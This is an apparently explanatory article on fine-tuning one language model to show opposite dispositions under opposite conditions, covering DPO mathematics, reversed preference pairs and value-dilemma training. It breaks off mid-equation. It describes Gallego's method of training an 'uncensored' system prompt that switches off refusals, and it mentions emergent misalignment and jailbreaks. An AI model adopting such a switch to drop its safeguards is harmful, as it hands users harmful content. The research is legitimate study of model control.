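# Training One Language Model to Hold Opposing Value Dispositions

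## What it means for one model to hold opposing dispositions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers do most of the training on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune the model by training it further on far fewer examples until it answers the way they want. Usually they want one way of answering, but a smaller line of research tries to train a single set of weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) to give one kind of answer under one instruction and the opposite kind under another.

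Suppose a woman with a mortgage and a permanent job at an insurance company asks a model whether to accept an offer from a start-up with eleven employees and enough money for fourteen months. Two advisers could give her reasonable but incompatible answers. A risk-averse adviser would tell her to stay, because her salary is certain, she will still have a mortgage to pay, and young companies often fail. A risk-taking adviser would tell her to go, because her shares might be worth a great deal one day and she could probably find another insurance job if they weren't.

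A *disposition* is a stable tendency to choose or answer in a certain way across many situations. To count as risk-averse, a model would have to favour the cautious option on careers, pensions, elective surgery and driving through snow, not just in one piece of career advice. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the model feels caution or enjoys a gamble.

Two preferences are *mutually exclusive* when no single response to the same input can satisfy both. A reply can be both brief and polite, but it can't recommend both staying and going, and a reply that only lists the merits of each satisfies neither preference. The model therefore needs some part of its input, called the *condition*, to indicate which disposition to show. The condition is often a *system prompt*, which is text that the operator of a chat service places before the user's first message. It can also be a sentence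 describing a preference, a special token (a reserved symbol with no ordinary meaning) or some feature of the scenario.

To teach a model to use the condition, researchers mostly rely on *paired contrastive data*, in which the same scenario appears twice, under opposite conditions and with opposite target answers. The woman's question would appear once after "You avoid risk" with "stay" as the target, and once after "You embrace risk" with "go". *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) built such pairs for harmless and uncensored answers, and *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) built them for everyday value conflicts, including conflicts over risk. Putting the wanted attribute into the input is an older idea. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on answers labelled with scores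 for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, so that a user could set the scores when asking.

### Training on answers and training on comparisons

Two fine-tuning methods recur in the experiments. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer collects inputs, writes or generates a target answer for each, and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. If π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after input x, then the loss, the number that training reduces, is −log π(y|x). The loss is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

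*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from comparisons instead. Each example holds an input, an answer that somebody preferred and an answer that they rejected. Training starts from a model that has usually been through SFT already, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of it, written π_ref, as a reference. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ the quantity that matters is

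Δ = log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

The two log-ratios measure how much training has raised or lowered each answer's probability relative to the frozen copy. Their difference is Δ, and e^Δ is the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of y₁ against y₂. When y₁ is the preferred answer, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), in the notation of *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A small β permits big changes because the odds must change a lot before βΔ becomes large.

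Rafailov and colleagues base the formula on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice in which each answer has one hidden score, shared by all labellers, and the chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ of the difference in scores. The model does not fit two advisers who reliably rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### Opposite labels without a condition

Imagine that a developer pools the answers of both advisers and leaves out the instructions. The woman's question now occurs many times, with "stay" as the target in 55% of cases and "go" in 45%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each answer be a single token, the unit (a word or part of one) in which a model reads and writes. The average SFT loss is

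−0.55 log π(stay) − 0.45 log π(go)

and it reaches its minimum when the model gives "stay" a probability of exactly 0.55. The same holds in general. The expected loss equals the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, plus a measure of the mismatch between model and data, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The optimum is therefore the mixture

π(y|x) = Σ w(p) π(y|x,p)

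where p runs over the dispositions, w(p) is the share of examples that each one contributed, and π(y|x,p) is the way an adviser with disposition p answers. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, write the same sum for a group of people who hold different beliefs about a question, with the frequency of each belief as its weight.

A model at this optimum is a lottery. It recommends the insurance company a little more than half the time, and the user has no means of choosing the adviser. In practice even the lottery rarely survives, because developers often sample at a low *temperature*, a setting that sharpens the probabilities before the model draws from them. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.1, the setting that Wang and colleagues used for inference, the chance of "stay" becomes

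0.55¹⁰ / (0.55¹⁰ + 0.45¹⁰) ≈ 0.88

The risk-taking adviser supplied 45% of the training data but accounts for about 12% of the answers. Someone who tried the model a few times would probably conclude that it was simply cautious.

Longer answers complicate this, since each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Once a reply has begun "Take the offer", the rest of it will almost certainly argue for the start-up. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism with a model trained on a blend of Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer from the preceding text which source it is continuing, so its prediction is a mixture over sources, with weights that depend on that text. A few Reddit-like sentences can shift it into what the paper calls a "Reddit mode". The weights w(p) in the formula above are therefore not fixed at 55 and 45. A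 user who writes about bold moves and regret may get the risk-taking adviser, and one who mentions the mortgage twice may get the other, though nobody designed either cue.

DPO behaves differently and on the whole worse. Let a share q of the labels prefer y₁ and the remaining 1 − q prefer y₂. Swapping the two answers flips the sign of Δ, so the average loss is

L(Δ) = −q log σ(βΔ) − (1 − q) log σ(−βΔ)

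Differentiating with respect to βΔ gives σ(βΔ) − q. The derivative rises steadily with βΔ, so the loss has a single minimum, where

σ(βΔ) = q, or equally Δ = (1/β) log [q / (1 − q)]

Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to how wrongly the model currently orders it. As the model moves towards the majority answer, the majority pairs contribute less and the minority pairs contribute more, until the two contributions cancel. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies the same relation to mislabelled data, treating the model's implicit reward difference, βΔ, as a natural estimate of the log-odds of the label.

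With equal shares, q is 0.5 and Δ is zero, so training leaves the odds where the frozen copy had them. A model that already recommended the safe job nineteen times in twenty would go on doing so. The lowest loss it can reach is log 2, about 0.693, which is the loss from giving each answer an even chance of being the preferred one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result for labelling errors. When half the labels are flipped, the corrected loss divides by zero and the model can learn nothing from the data. The labels in the job example are not errors, because each adviser was consistent, but without the condition the training procedure cannot distinguish consistent disagreement from noise.

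Unequal shares are more dangerous. With q = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the log-odds of the label are log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, so Δ is about 8.47, which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^8.47, or about 4,800. If the frozen copy gave the two answers equal odds, the minority answer would now appear about once in 4,800 replies. Under the same β, a 55/45 split multiplies the odds by 7.4, so a model that began with equal odds would give the majority answer 88% of the time. Low-temperature sampling produced the same figure above because a β of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1 both raise the odds in the labels to the tenth power. Using both raises them to the hundredth power, which turns a 55/45 split into odds of roughly 500 million to one.

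These figures describe the exact optimum, and a short training run may stop well before it. Yao and colleagues did see margins move in the predicted direction when they used DPO to train GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, two small open models, on data in which people's opinions conflicted. The margin between chosen and rejected answers, βΔ in the notation used here, grew during training for majority opinions, while for minority opinions it stayed negative and kept getting worse. This matches the formula, in which the minority's margin is the majority's with the sign reversed.

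When only two answers are available, training either favours one side or changes nothing, but a third answer makes a blend possible. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO on labels from a mixed population ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. In their example, three equally common types of reader compare summaries of three lengths. One type strongly prefers long summaries (scoring long 4, medium 1 and short 0), another strongly prefers short ones (with the scores for long and short swapped), and the third slightly prefers medium (scoring it 1 and the others 0). Long and short each average 4/3 across the readers, and medium averages 1. DPO still favours medium because it narrowly wins more of the pairwise comparisons,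 and the labels record which summary a reader preferred but not by how much. For the woman with the mortgage, the equivalent would be a reply recommending six months of unpaid leave to try the start-up, which neither adviser much likes.

Which side wins can also depend on details of the data unrelated to anyone's preferences. In another of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues show that no amount of anonymously labeled data is enough to recover the average score across types. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for the general problem, in which the labels depend on information that the model does not receive.

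### What the condition changes

If the hidden information is which adviser gave the answer, the developer can put it in the input. The model then learns π(y|x,p) directly instead of a sum over dispositions. The woman's question preceded by "You avoid risk" is a different input from the same question preceded by "You embrace risk", so a model can answer them differently without contradiction. Under SFT, the optimum is each adviser's own distribution. Under DPO, the share q, which previously fell between 0 and 1, goes to 1 under one condition and to 0 under the other.

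With perfectly one-sided labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows, because no finite Δ satisfies σ(βΔ) = 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the general concern that DPO can be under-regularised and converge on deterministic answers. How extreme the two advisers become then depends much more on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training than on how extreme the people behind the labels were.

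It also matters that the same scenario appears on both sides. If all the cautious examples were about medicine and all the bold ones about careers, a model could fit the data perfectly by using the topic and ignoring the instruction. Pairing prevents this. Castillo and colleagues show that the lowest loss a model can reach without the condition exceeds the lowest it can reach with it by exactly the amount of information about the answer that only the condition carries. The model learns to use the condition because doing so removes this extra loss. In the job example, with equal numbers on each side and one fixed answer per adviser, the gap is log 2, or one bit, which is all the uncertainty about the answer, so the scenario alone doesn't help predict it. Castillo and colleagues seek the same pressure in pretraining, and they create it partly by splicing documents together so that the preceding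 text predicts less of what follows.

The algebra treats the probabilities after each input as if they could change independently, but in a real network every input passes through the same weights. An update that makes "go" more likely after "You embrace risk" will usually also change the answers after "You avoid risk" and after no instruction. Some of this carry-over is useful, because without it a model would learn nothing about questions outside its training data. But it also means that removing the contradiction from the data does not guarantee two separate dispositions in the model, so each model has to be tested for them.

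### Four tests of separation

*Separation* means how well a model keeps the two dispositions apart, and four tests together give a fair picture of it.

The most obvious test is to give the model each condition in turn, on scenarios it has not seen, and count how often its answer fits the condition. The two counts have to stay separate because an average would hide which disposition the model has lost. For example, a model that tells everyone to keep the safe job scores 100% under the cautious condition and 0% under the bold one, which averages to 50%. If a model shows one disposition, or a blend of both, whatever the condition, the result is called *collapse*. The scores also have to be compared with those of the same model before fine-tuning, because many chat models will play a cautious or a reckless adviser quite well when prompted.

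*Default behaviour* is what the model does when no condition is present. Strictly paired data contain no examples of this case, so the loss does not directly constrain it. The unconditioned model may behave as it did before fine-tuning, drift towards one adviser or turn into the lottery described earlier. *Leakage* occurs when behaviour trained under one condition appears under another, or under none. Developers can detect it by asking the model the same questions without any condition before and after fine-tuning. A shifted default may be harmless if every deployment has a system prompt, but it is serious if nobody wants the model to show one of the two dispositions in public use.

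The best-known case of narrow training that spreads is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data leads to broad harmful behaviour. In the original example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to drop its refusals, because the misaligned model may still refuse a directly harmful request. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across evaluation questions, so a short list of test questions can miss it.

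To check when each disposition applies, the tester varies the wording of the condition. "Put safety first with my money" means much the same as "You avoid risk" and should produce the same cautious advice. "Do not be risk-averse" should not, although it shares most of its words with the cautious condition. A system prompt that asks for careful proofreading, or a user who mentions a reckless brother, only resembles a condition and should not change the model's default behaviour. A model that has memorised two exact strings would respond correctly to those strings but fail on the paraphrase. One that reacts to any mention of risk would handle the paraphrase but fail on the negation and the reckless brother. When the condition is ordinary text, it also arrives through the same channel as everything the user writes, so later text can work against it. Castillo and colleagues regard this shared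 channel as the underlying cause of many failures of control, and they built a model that receives its conditions through a separate encoder, which the main text cannot alter.

The remaining test examines the model's internal representations, or activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads and writes text. Two models can give identical answers to every test question but produce them in different ways. One might compute a single quantity, such as appetite for risk, and use the condition to set its sign. Another might compute general-purpose advice and swap the recommendation near the end whenever a certain phrase is present. The difference matters because the two models would probably give different answers on inputs that nobody has tried. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, using both prompts like those in the training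 data and unrelated evaluation prompts. They found moderate-to-high overlap between the shifts in activations on the two sets of prompts. Such overlap would be expected if the training had changed something general in the model, but it does not by itself prove that the shared shift caused the bad answers.

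## Reversing preference pairs under opposite system prompts

Reversed preference pairs go back to Configurable Safety Tuning, which Gallego published in March 2024. The method deals with refusals. A bank may want its chatbot to refuse any dubious request, while a firm that trains content moderators may need a model that will write dubious material for them to practise on. With ordinary DPO, each would have to fine-tune its own copy of the model. Gallego wanted both to use the same weights and change only the system prompt.

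The pairs need no human labellers. A model first answers a request x without restraint, which gives the original answer y₀. It then receives a prompt to criticise that answer and rewrite it so that it is harmless, which gives a safer answer y₁. Researchers call this procedure *self-critique*. An ordinary safety run would train on "y₁ beats y₀" and stop there, but Gallego enters every pair twice:

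- under s₀: request x, with y₀ preferred to y₁
- under s₁: request x, with y₁ preferred to y₀

The system prompt s₀ is "You are an uncensored AI assistant", and s₁ is "You are a helpful yet harmless assistant that avoids generating illegal or harmful content". The second copy of each preference pair requires no new writing, since both answers already exist.

### When a pair can be reversed

Gallego justifies the second copy with an identity. Writing P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x, s) for the probability that y₁ is the better answer to x under system prompt s,

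P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x, s₁) = 1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x, s₀) = P(y₀ ≻ y₁ | x, s₀)

The second equality holds because, without ties, one of the two answers must be preferred. The first is an assumption about the prompts. In the Bradley-Terry model, it means that replacing s₀ with s₁ reverses the sign of the gap between the hidden scores of y₁ and y₀ but keeps its size. Gallego's labels show only which answer is preferred, not by how much, so in practice only the sign has to change, but it must change on every pair.

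Some reversed pairs would not match what a person who wants an uncensored assistant prefers. Suppose an otherwise sound answer about cleaning a bathroom recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas, and the revision drops that step. That person would still prefer the revision, but the reversed pair trains the model to recommend the mixture. The same problem arises when a revision happens to correct a date or explain something more clearly.

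Lifting a restriction also differs from asking for its opposite. An operator who switches off a safety filter may have no preference between the two answers, so that P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x, s₀) is 0.5. The identity would then make it 0.5 under the safe prompt as well, which is wrong. The method works only if "uncensored" means "prefers the unrevised answer", which is more than most people would mean by it. Gallego's experiments use *Harmful Behaviors*, a collection of adversarial requests for harmful content. The assumption is most plausible there because the two answers differ mainly in whether they help.

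The effect on training shows up in the loss. Let Δ₁ and Δ₀ be the quantity Δ from the DPO formula, measured for y₁ against y₀ under the safe and the uncensored prompt. Together the two copies contribute

−log σ(βΔ₁) − log σ(−βΔ₀)

Now split the two gaps into a common part c and a difference d, so that Δ₁ = c + d and Δ₀ = c − d. The loss becomes

−log σ(β(d + c)) − log σ(β(d − c))

This loss is convex and has the same value at c and −c, so for any given d it is lowest at c = 0. Training therefore favours a larger difference in behaviour between the two prompts and does not reward the model for becoming safer, or less safe, under both. A model that ignored the system prompt would have d = 0, and its loss could never fall below 2 log 2 per pair, the same limit that evenly split labels impose.

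Plain DPO on the safe copies alone has only the first of the two terms, and a larger c lowers that term just as well as a larger d. Since the model uses the same weights under both prompts, a general shift towards safe answers is probably the easier of the two to learn.

### What the two prompts did after training

Gallego fine-tuned two open models, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral with 7 billion weights and SOLAR-Instruct with 10.7 billion. The baseline was plain DPO on the same synthetic pairs, using only the safe prompt and always preferring the safe answer. Each model then answered a set of test requests under both prompts, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer fitted its prompt. The judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99.2% on held-out examples. A model's score of 1.00 under the uncensored prompt means every answer was uncensored.

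A second experiment added data from another synthetic dataset, in which the model answers either as an honest AI assistant or as a character the system prompt describes. The table gives the scores for the safe and uncensored prompts in both experiments.

| Model | Training | Safe, first | Uncensored, first | Safe, second | Uncensored, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | none | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
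| OpenHermes-7B | plain DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes-7B | reversed pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | none | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | plain DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | reversed pairs | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The plain DPO rows show a clear collapse. After plain DPO, SOLAR gave the safe kind of answer every time under both prompts. Before training, it had followed the uncensored prompt on 65% of the requests in the first experiment, so DPO removed an existing separation. No training example favoured safe answers under the uncensored prompt. The behaviour spread there from the safe prompt, as one would expect from the algebra for c.

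With reversed pairs, both scores are close to perfect. However, the baseline never saw the uncensored prompt in training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reversing the preference and how much from including examples of a second prompt. Training a model with SFT on y₀ under s₀ and y₁ under s₁ would have helped to separate these effects, but Gallego did not do this.

The scores for untrained SOLAR show that the measurements are imprecise. The same weights scored 0.88 and 0.65 in the first experiment but 0.77 and 0.38 in the second. Training can't explain the 27-point gap, so it must come from the evaluation, perhaps from a different sample of requests, randomness in the answers or the judge. Gallego doesn't explain the gap or give error bars or the number of test requests. The fall to 0.00 is large from either starting score, but the difference between 1.00 and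 0.96 is probably not meaningful.

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Gallego ran four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. SOLAR's average barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.3. OpenHermes's average rose from 66.2 to 68.6, but all of the net gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 52.2 to 61.7, and the honest-assistant examples in the second experiment may well explain that increase.

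Gallego measured all the safety scores with the exact two system prompts used in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would behave with a differently worded prompt such as "Answer everything, however unpleasant", or with no system prompt. Gallego also didn't check whether the uncensored prompt made answers to ordinary questions worse, and the assumption behind the reversal is weakest for those questions.

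### Graded prompts in place of two opposites

A user might want partial restraint, which a single pair of opposite prompts cannot provide. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, June 2025) extended the method to graded levels of a trait, in this case writing style.

The data start from a rubric, which lists weighted criteria and describes good and bad work for each. One of Gallego's rubrics rewards absurd, broken-up prose and another rewards ornate prose. A stronger "teacher" model receives the rubric, a writing task and a target score, and writes a text meant to earn that score. The teacher also condenses each combination of rubric and score into a system prompt of two or three sentences. For a film review, a low target on the absurdist rubric becomes a request for a "clear, concise, and completely conventional style", while a very high target becomes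 a request for text that is "fragmented, illogical, and filled with unexpected connections".

Two target scores on one rubric give two system prompts, s₁ and s₂, and two texts, y₁ and y₂. The DPO data contain the pair in both directions, with y₁ preferred under s₁ and y₂ preferred under s₂. This resembles the earlier method, Configurable Safety Tuning, but makes a milder assumption. In that method, y₀ was the model's first response. Here the teacher wrote each text to suit its own prompt, so the two prompts needn't be opposites. Each text only has to fit its own prompt better than the other text does. With three levels, the prompts couldn't all be opposites, since under a prompt for moderate ornament, the moderate text should be preferred to both the plain one and the extravagant one.

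This depends heavily on the teacher, so Gallego checked whether teachers could hit a target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their texts out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.1 and o3-mini 23.1 when the target was low, and 96.3 and 97.9 when it was extremely high. Without a rubric, they scored 80.1 and 71.0.

The final dataset had only 900 examples, from four rubrics and three levels. Gallego trained five models on it for one pass, ranging from 4 to 24 billion weights. Claude scored their answers, and Gallego sorted the scores into three bands, with cuts at 40 and 92.5. He then counted how often an answer fell in the band specified in its system prompt. Mistral-Nemo-12B improved from 60% to 83%, and Mistral-Small-24B from 52% to 78%. Phi-4-14B had the smallest gain, from 68% to 77%.

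The rank correlations make those gains look less like a new ability. Spearman's ρ measures whether higher targets led to higher marks, regardless of the bands, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Training raised ρ only from 0.92 to 0.93 for Phi-4 and from 0.90 to 0.93 for Qwen3-4B. These models could already distinguish "more ornate" from "less ornate", and training mainly made them go far enough to cross the cuts. Mistral-Nemo, however, gained on both measures, with ρ rising from 0.74 to 0.93.

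Gallego also found that training helped when Mistral-Nemo wrote several answers and a judge picked the best, regardless of the number of answers. But the test again used the system prompts from the training set. The paper also suggests rubrics for safety levels but reports results only for style, and these don't establish whether a model can learn to hold two attitudes to risk.

### Ten instructions for the same request

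In January 2026, Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues introduced ECLIPTICA, a benchmark that tests how a model's answers change when only the instruction changes. Gallego's tests leave this question mostly open. The benchmark has 300 user requests, 25 from each of twelve subject areas, and pairs each request with ten instructions, for 3,000 cases. For example, "How should we handle corporate tax avoidance?" appears once with each instruction, including one to prioritise proven practices, one to support forward-thinking approaches and one to be brief. Because the request stays the same, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the instruction.

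A model's score is its *fidelity* multiplied by its *shift*. Fidelity measures how closely an answer resembles the characteristics expected from its instruction, such as "cautious" or "innovative". Shift measures how much the answers to one request differ in meaning. Multiplying the two penalises both a model that gives everyone the same answer and one whose answers vary at random. The highest possible score is 1.

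Few of the ten instructions are mutually exclusive. A single answer can be concise, professional and aware of regulations, and only the conservative and liberal instructions come close to describing opposed dispositions. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to intimidate a neighbour. All ten sample answers refuse, although they differ in tone and in the advice they offer instead.

Along with the benchmark, Wanaskar and colleagues propose a training method called CITA, for Contrastive Instruction-Tuned Alignment. Each example has an instruction I, a request x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss is

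L = E[−log σ(βΔ)] + λ E[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

with Δ = log π(y⁺|I,x) − log π(y⁻|I,x), where E stands for the average over the training examples.

The first term widens the gap between the two answers. It is the DPO preference loss with the instruction added to the input. Δ as written here omits the frozen copy, but the training runs use the standard DPO loss, which includes it.

The KL in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen reference model π₀. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and λ scales the term. Wanaskar and colleagues worry that with many instructions the updates will interfere until one instruction dominates, and they want the KL term to keep the model close enough to its starting point that every instruction still works. Their overview of the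 method also shows a third term, α E[‖∇Δ‖²], which penalises a gap that shifts sharply with small changes in the weights, but this term is not in the loss they describe using for training.

The second term also differs between the theory and the code. A true KL divergence averages log(π/π₀) over answers sampled from the model. The code instead averages it over the fixed preferred and rejected answers in the dataset. That average can fall below zero, and training can reduce it by making both answers less likely, so it doesn't keep the model close to π₀ as a true KL divergence would.

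The training data pose a bigger problem for the present question. The argument for CITA depends on different instructions calling for incompatible answers to the same request, so that a model has to use the instruction to lower its loss. According to the paper's appendix, the training pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of questions with one safe and one unsafe answer. The instruction names the kind of harm involved and asks for a safe and helpful reply. The safe answer is always preferred, so no pair is ever reversed, and a model could reach a low loss by always favouring the safe answer and ignoring the instruction.

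Wanaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with CITA, with DPO and with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which score answers the model writes during training. Their main result is an "instruction-alignment efficiency" of 86.7% for CITA, against 56.1% for DPO, 36.1% for GRPO and 20.4% for PPO. These percentages are normalised gains averaged over five benchmarks, not the share of instructions the model followed. On the length benchmark, CITA's answers were only 14% longer when the instruction set a minimum of 200 words than when it set a maximum of 50.

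CITA scored lowest on ECLIPTICA of the four methods trained with instructions, at 0.367 against 0.389 for DPO. DPO did best on the test closest to Gallego's, in which one instruction is to refuse anything potentially harmful and the other is to refuse only what is clearly dangerous. The refusal rates under the two instructions differed by 49 percentage points for DPO and 40 for CITA. Wanaskar and colleagues reply that DPO makes larger but less reliable shifts, citing CITA's lead on the other three benchmarks. But one of those benchmarks uses a single general safety instruction, so it doesn't measure switching. On another, which compares honest with confident answers, CITA's score of 0.013 was much smaller than its error margin of 0.19.

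The gains are hard to interpret because each one is the difference between a model trained and tested with instructions and a model trained and tested without them. Some gain is almost guaranteed, since a model can't respond to instructions it doesn't receive. An ordinary chat model given the same ten instructions might show much of the same gain, but the reported scores don't include one.

The evidence that the KL term is needed is also incomplete. When Wanaskar and colleagues set λ to zero, the ECLIPTICA score fell from 0.37 to 0.22, and they conclude that the term is essential. Yet plain DPO, which has no separate KL term, got the best score. CITA is a second round of training on top of a DPO model, so the score may have dropped only because a second round needs more regularization than the first.

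In another of their experiments, raising β from 0.10 to 0.20 widened the margin between preferred and rejected answers from 7.5 to 9.2 but lowered the ECLIPTICA score from 0.37 to 0.31. If the pairs always favour the safe answer, a wider margin mostly means a stronger tendency to give that answer, which would make the model less responsive to the instruction.

### Strengthening the prompt at inference

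A default persona can be so strong that the system prompt only slightly weakens it. A model told to play a six-year-old may well answer 1,538 degrees Celsius when asked for the melting point of iron. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) opens with this example. Its method changes how the model picks its next token and leaves the weights unchanged.

Before a model produces probabilities it computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. At each step, Dong and colleagues run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the wanted system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". If z_sys and z_def are the two sets of logits, the model draws its next token from

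softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

The difference in brackets is the change the wanted prompt makes relative to the default prompt, and α sets how much of that change to add. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary sampling. In terms of probabilities, each token's weight is proportional to p_sys × (p_sys/p_def)^α.

In the example of the woman with the mortgage, a model might answer "go" 40% of the time when told to embrace risk and 10% of the time with the default prompt. The odds of "go" against "stay" are then 2/3 with the risk prompt and 1/9 with the default, so the risk prompt multiplies them by six. With α = 1, the method multiplies the odds by six again, which raises them to 4 and the chance of "go" to 80%. With α = 2, the chance is 96%. If the risk prompt had made no difference to begin with, no value of α would change the odds.

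Replacing the default with a prompt that describes the unwanted behaviour recreates Gallego's pair of opposites without any training. This version produced one of the paper's headline results. In a test where an assistant for one subject, such as medicine, should refuse questions about anything else, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 18% of off-topic questions with ordinary prompting. With α = 3 and a contrasting prompt for an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, it refused 63%. It still accepted 96% of the questions it was supposed to answer, down from 99%. For off-topic questions written to trick the model, refusals rose only from 1.4% to 4.8%.

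The choice of contrast prompt matters a great deal. With the generic default prompt as the contrast and α = 2, the same model refused 81% of off-topic questions but accepted only 44% of legitimate ones. With this contrast, acceptance was lower at α = 2 than at α = 0 in all five models that Dong and colleagues tried. They describe acceptance as stable or rising as α grows, which is true for most of the models when the contrast is the explicit negative prompt.

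Their results also suggest that tests using only one wording may be unreliable. They tried five equivalent wordings of the system prompt on a benchmark of checkable instructions, such as length limits and output formats. Without the contrast, Qwen-2.5-7B's strict accuracy ranged from 57% to 64% depending on the wording. With α = 1, the range narrowed to 65–69%.

The method needs access to the model's logits and roughly doubles the computation for every answer. It can also make the model worse at the opposite behaviour. With ordinary prompting, Qwen-2.5-14B got 91% of school mathematics problems right even when told to act as a weak student. Setting α = 2 lowered this to 11%, as intended, but it also lowered the model's accuracy when it was told to act as a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

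## Paired fine-tuning on value dilemmas

Gallego's reversed pairs taught models when to refuse and how ornately to write. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to everyday decisions in a method called Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT). A sensible person could take either side in their scenarios, as with the job offer to the woman with the mortgage. Like Gallego's method, PFT shows the model each scenario under two opposite conditions, but it trains with SFT instead of DPO.

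Wang and colleagues want to personalise a model so that it takes whichever side of a dilemma the user currently prefers. This preference may depend on the situation and change over time. Someone may be careful with her savings but reckless on a motorbike, and an accident may change her attitude to either.

### The dilemmas and their labels

To train and test the method they built the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset (VCD), which has 4,652 multiple-choice items on four pairs of opposed values:

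- risk: risk-taking or risk-averse
- social: competitive or collaborative
- time: immediate or delayed gratification
- decision-making: intuitive or analytical

The definition of each value includes a strength and a weakness. For example, risk-averse people are reliable in a crisis but may miss out on growth.

Using a template, GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and options and labeled each option with the value it reflects. The template requires a specific, realistic question from everyday or professional life, with two to five options that are all reasonable and appealing in some way. The question must not mention either value, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by matching words in the question to words in the condition.

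Wang and colleagues then had human annotators check 200 of the scenarios. The annotators accepted more than 98% of GPT-4o's labels, agreed with each other 97% of the time, and confirmed that nearly every option fits only one side of its pair. However, they saw each label and only had to judge whether it was right. People tend to accept a plausible label they are shown, so asking the annotators to label the options from scratch would have been a stricter check. The check also could not show whether GPT-4o writes its cautious options in a recognisable style, which a model might learn instead of caution.

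The dataset allows two kinds of test. In the pick-one test, the model receives a preference and chooses one option, which counts as correct if its label matches that preference. Since each option belongs to one side, a model that ignored the preference would average 50%, whichever side it favored.

In the select-all test, the model must list every option that fits the preference. A complete list earns full marks and an incomplete one earns a fraction, but any option from the wrong side reduces the score to zero. The score therefore depends heavily on how accurately the model sorts the options, as well as on whether it follows the condition. A model that ignored the condition could average up to 50% here too, by always listing one side's complete set.

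### One loss for both answers

For a scenario x, let p₊ and p₋ be the two opposed preferences, such as risk-taking and risk-averse, and let y₊ and y₋ be the answers that fit them. PFT minimises the average of

λ₊ ℓ(x, p₊, y₊) + λ₋ ℓ(x, p₋, y₋)

where ℓ(x, p, y) = −log π(y|x,p) is the ordinary SFT loss, and λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each side counts. When both weights are 1, this is the same total that ordinary SFT minimises on a pool of examples from both sides. The two methods have the same optimum, so any difference between them must come from how training gets there.

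Wang and colleagues argue that the order of the updates matters. Suppose that training alternates, with a step on a p₊ example followed by a step on its p₋ counterpart. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two losses, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Starting from weights θ, the two steps lead to

θ − η(λ₊g₊ + λ₋g₋) + η²λ₊λ₋H₋g₊

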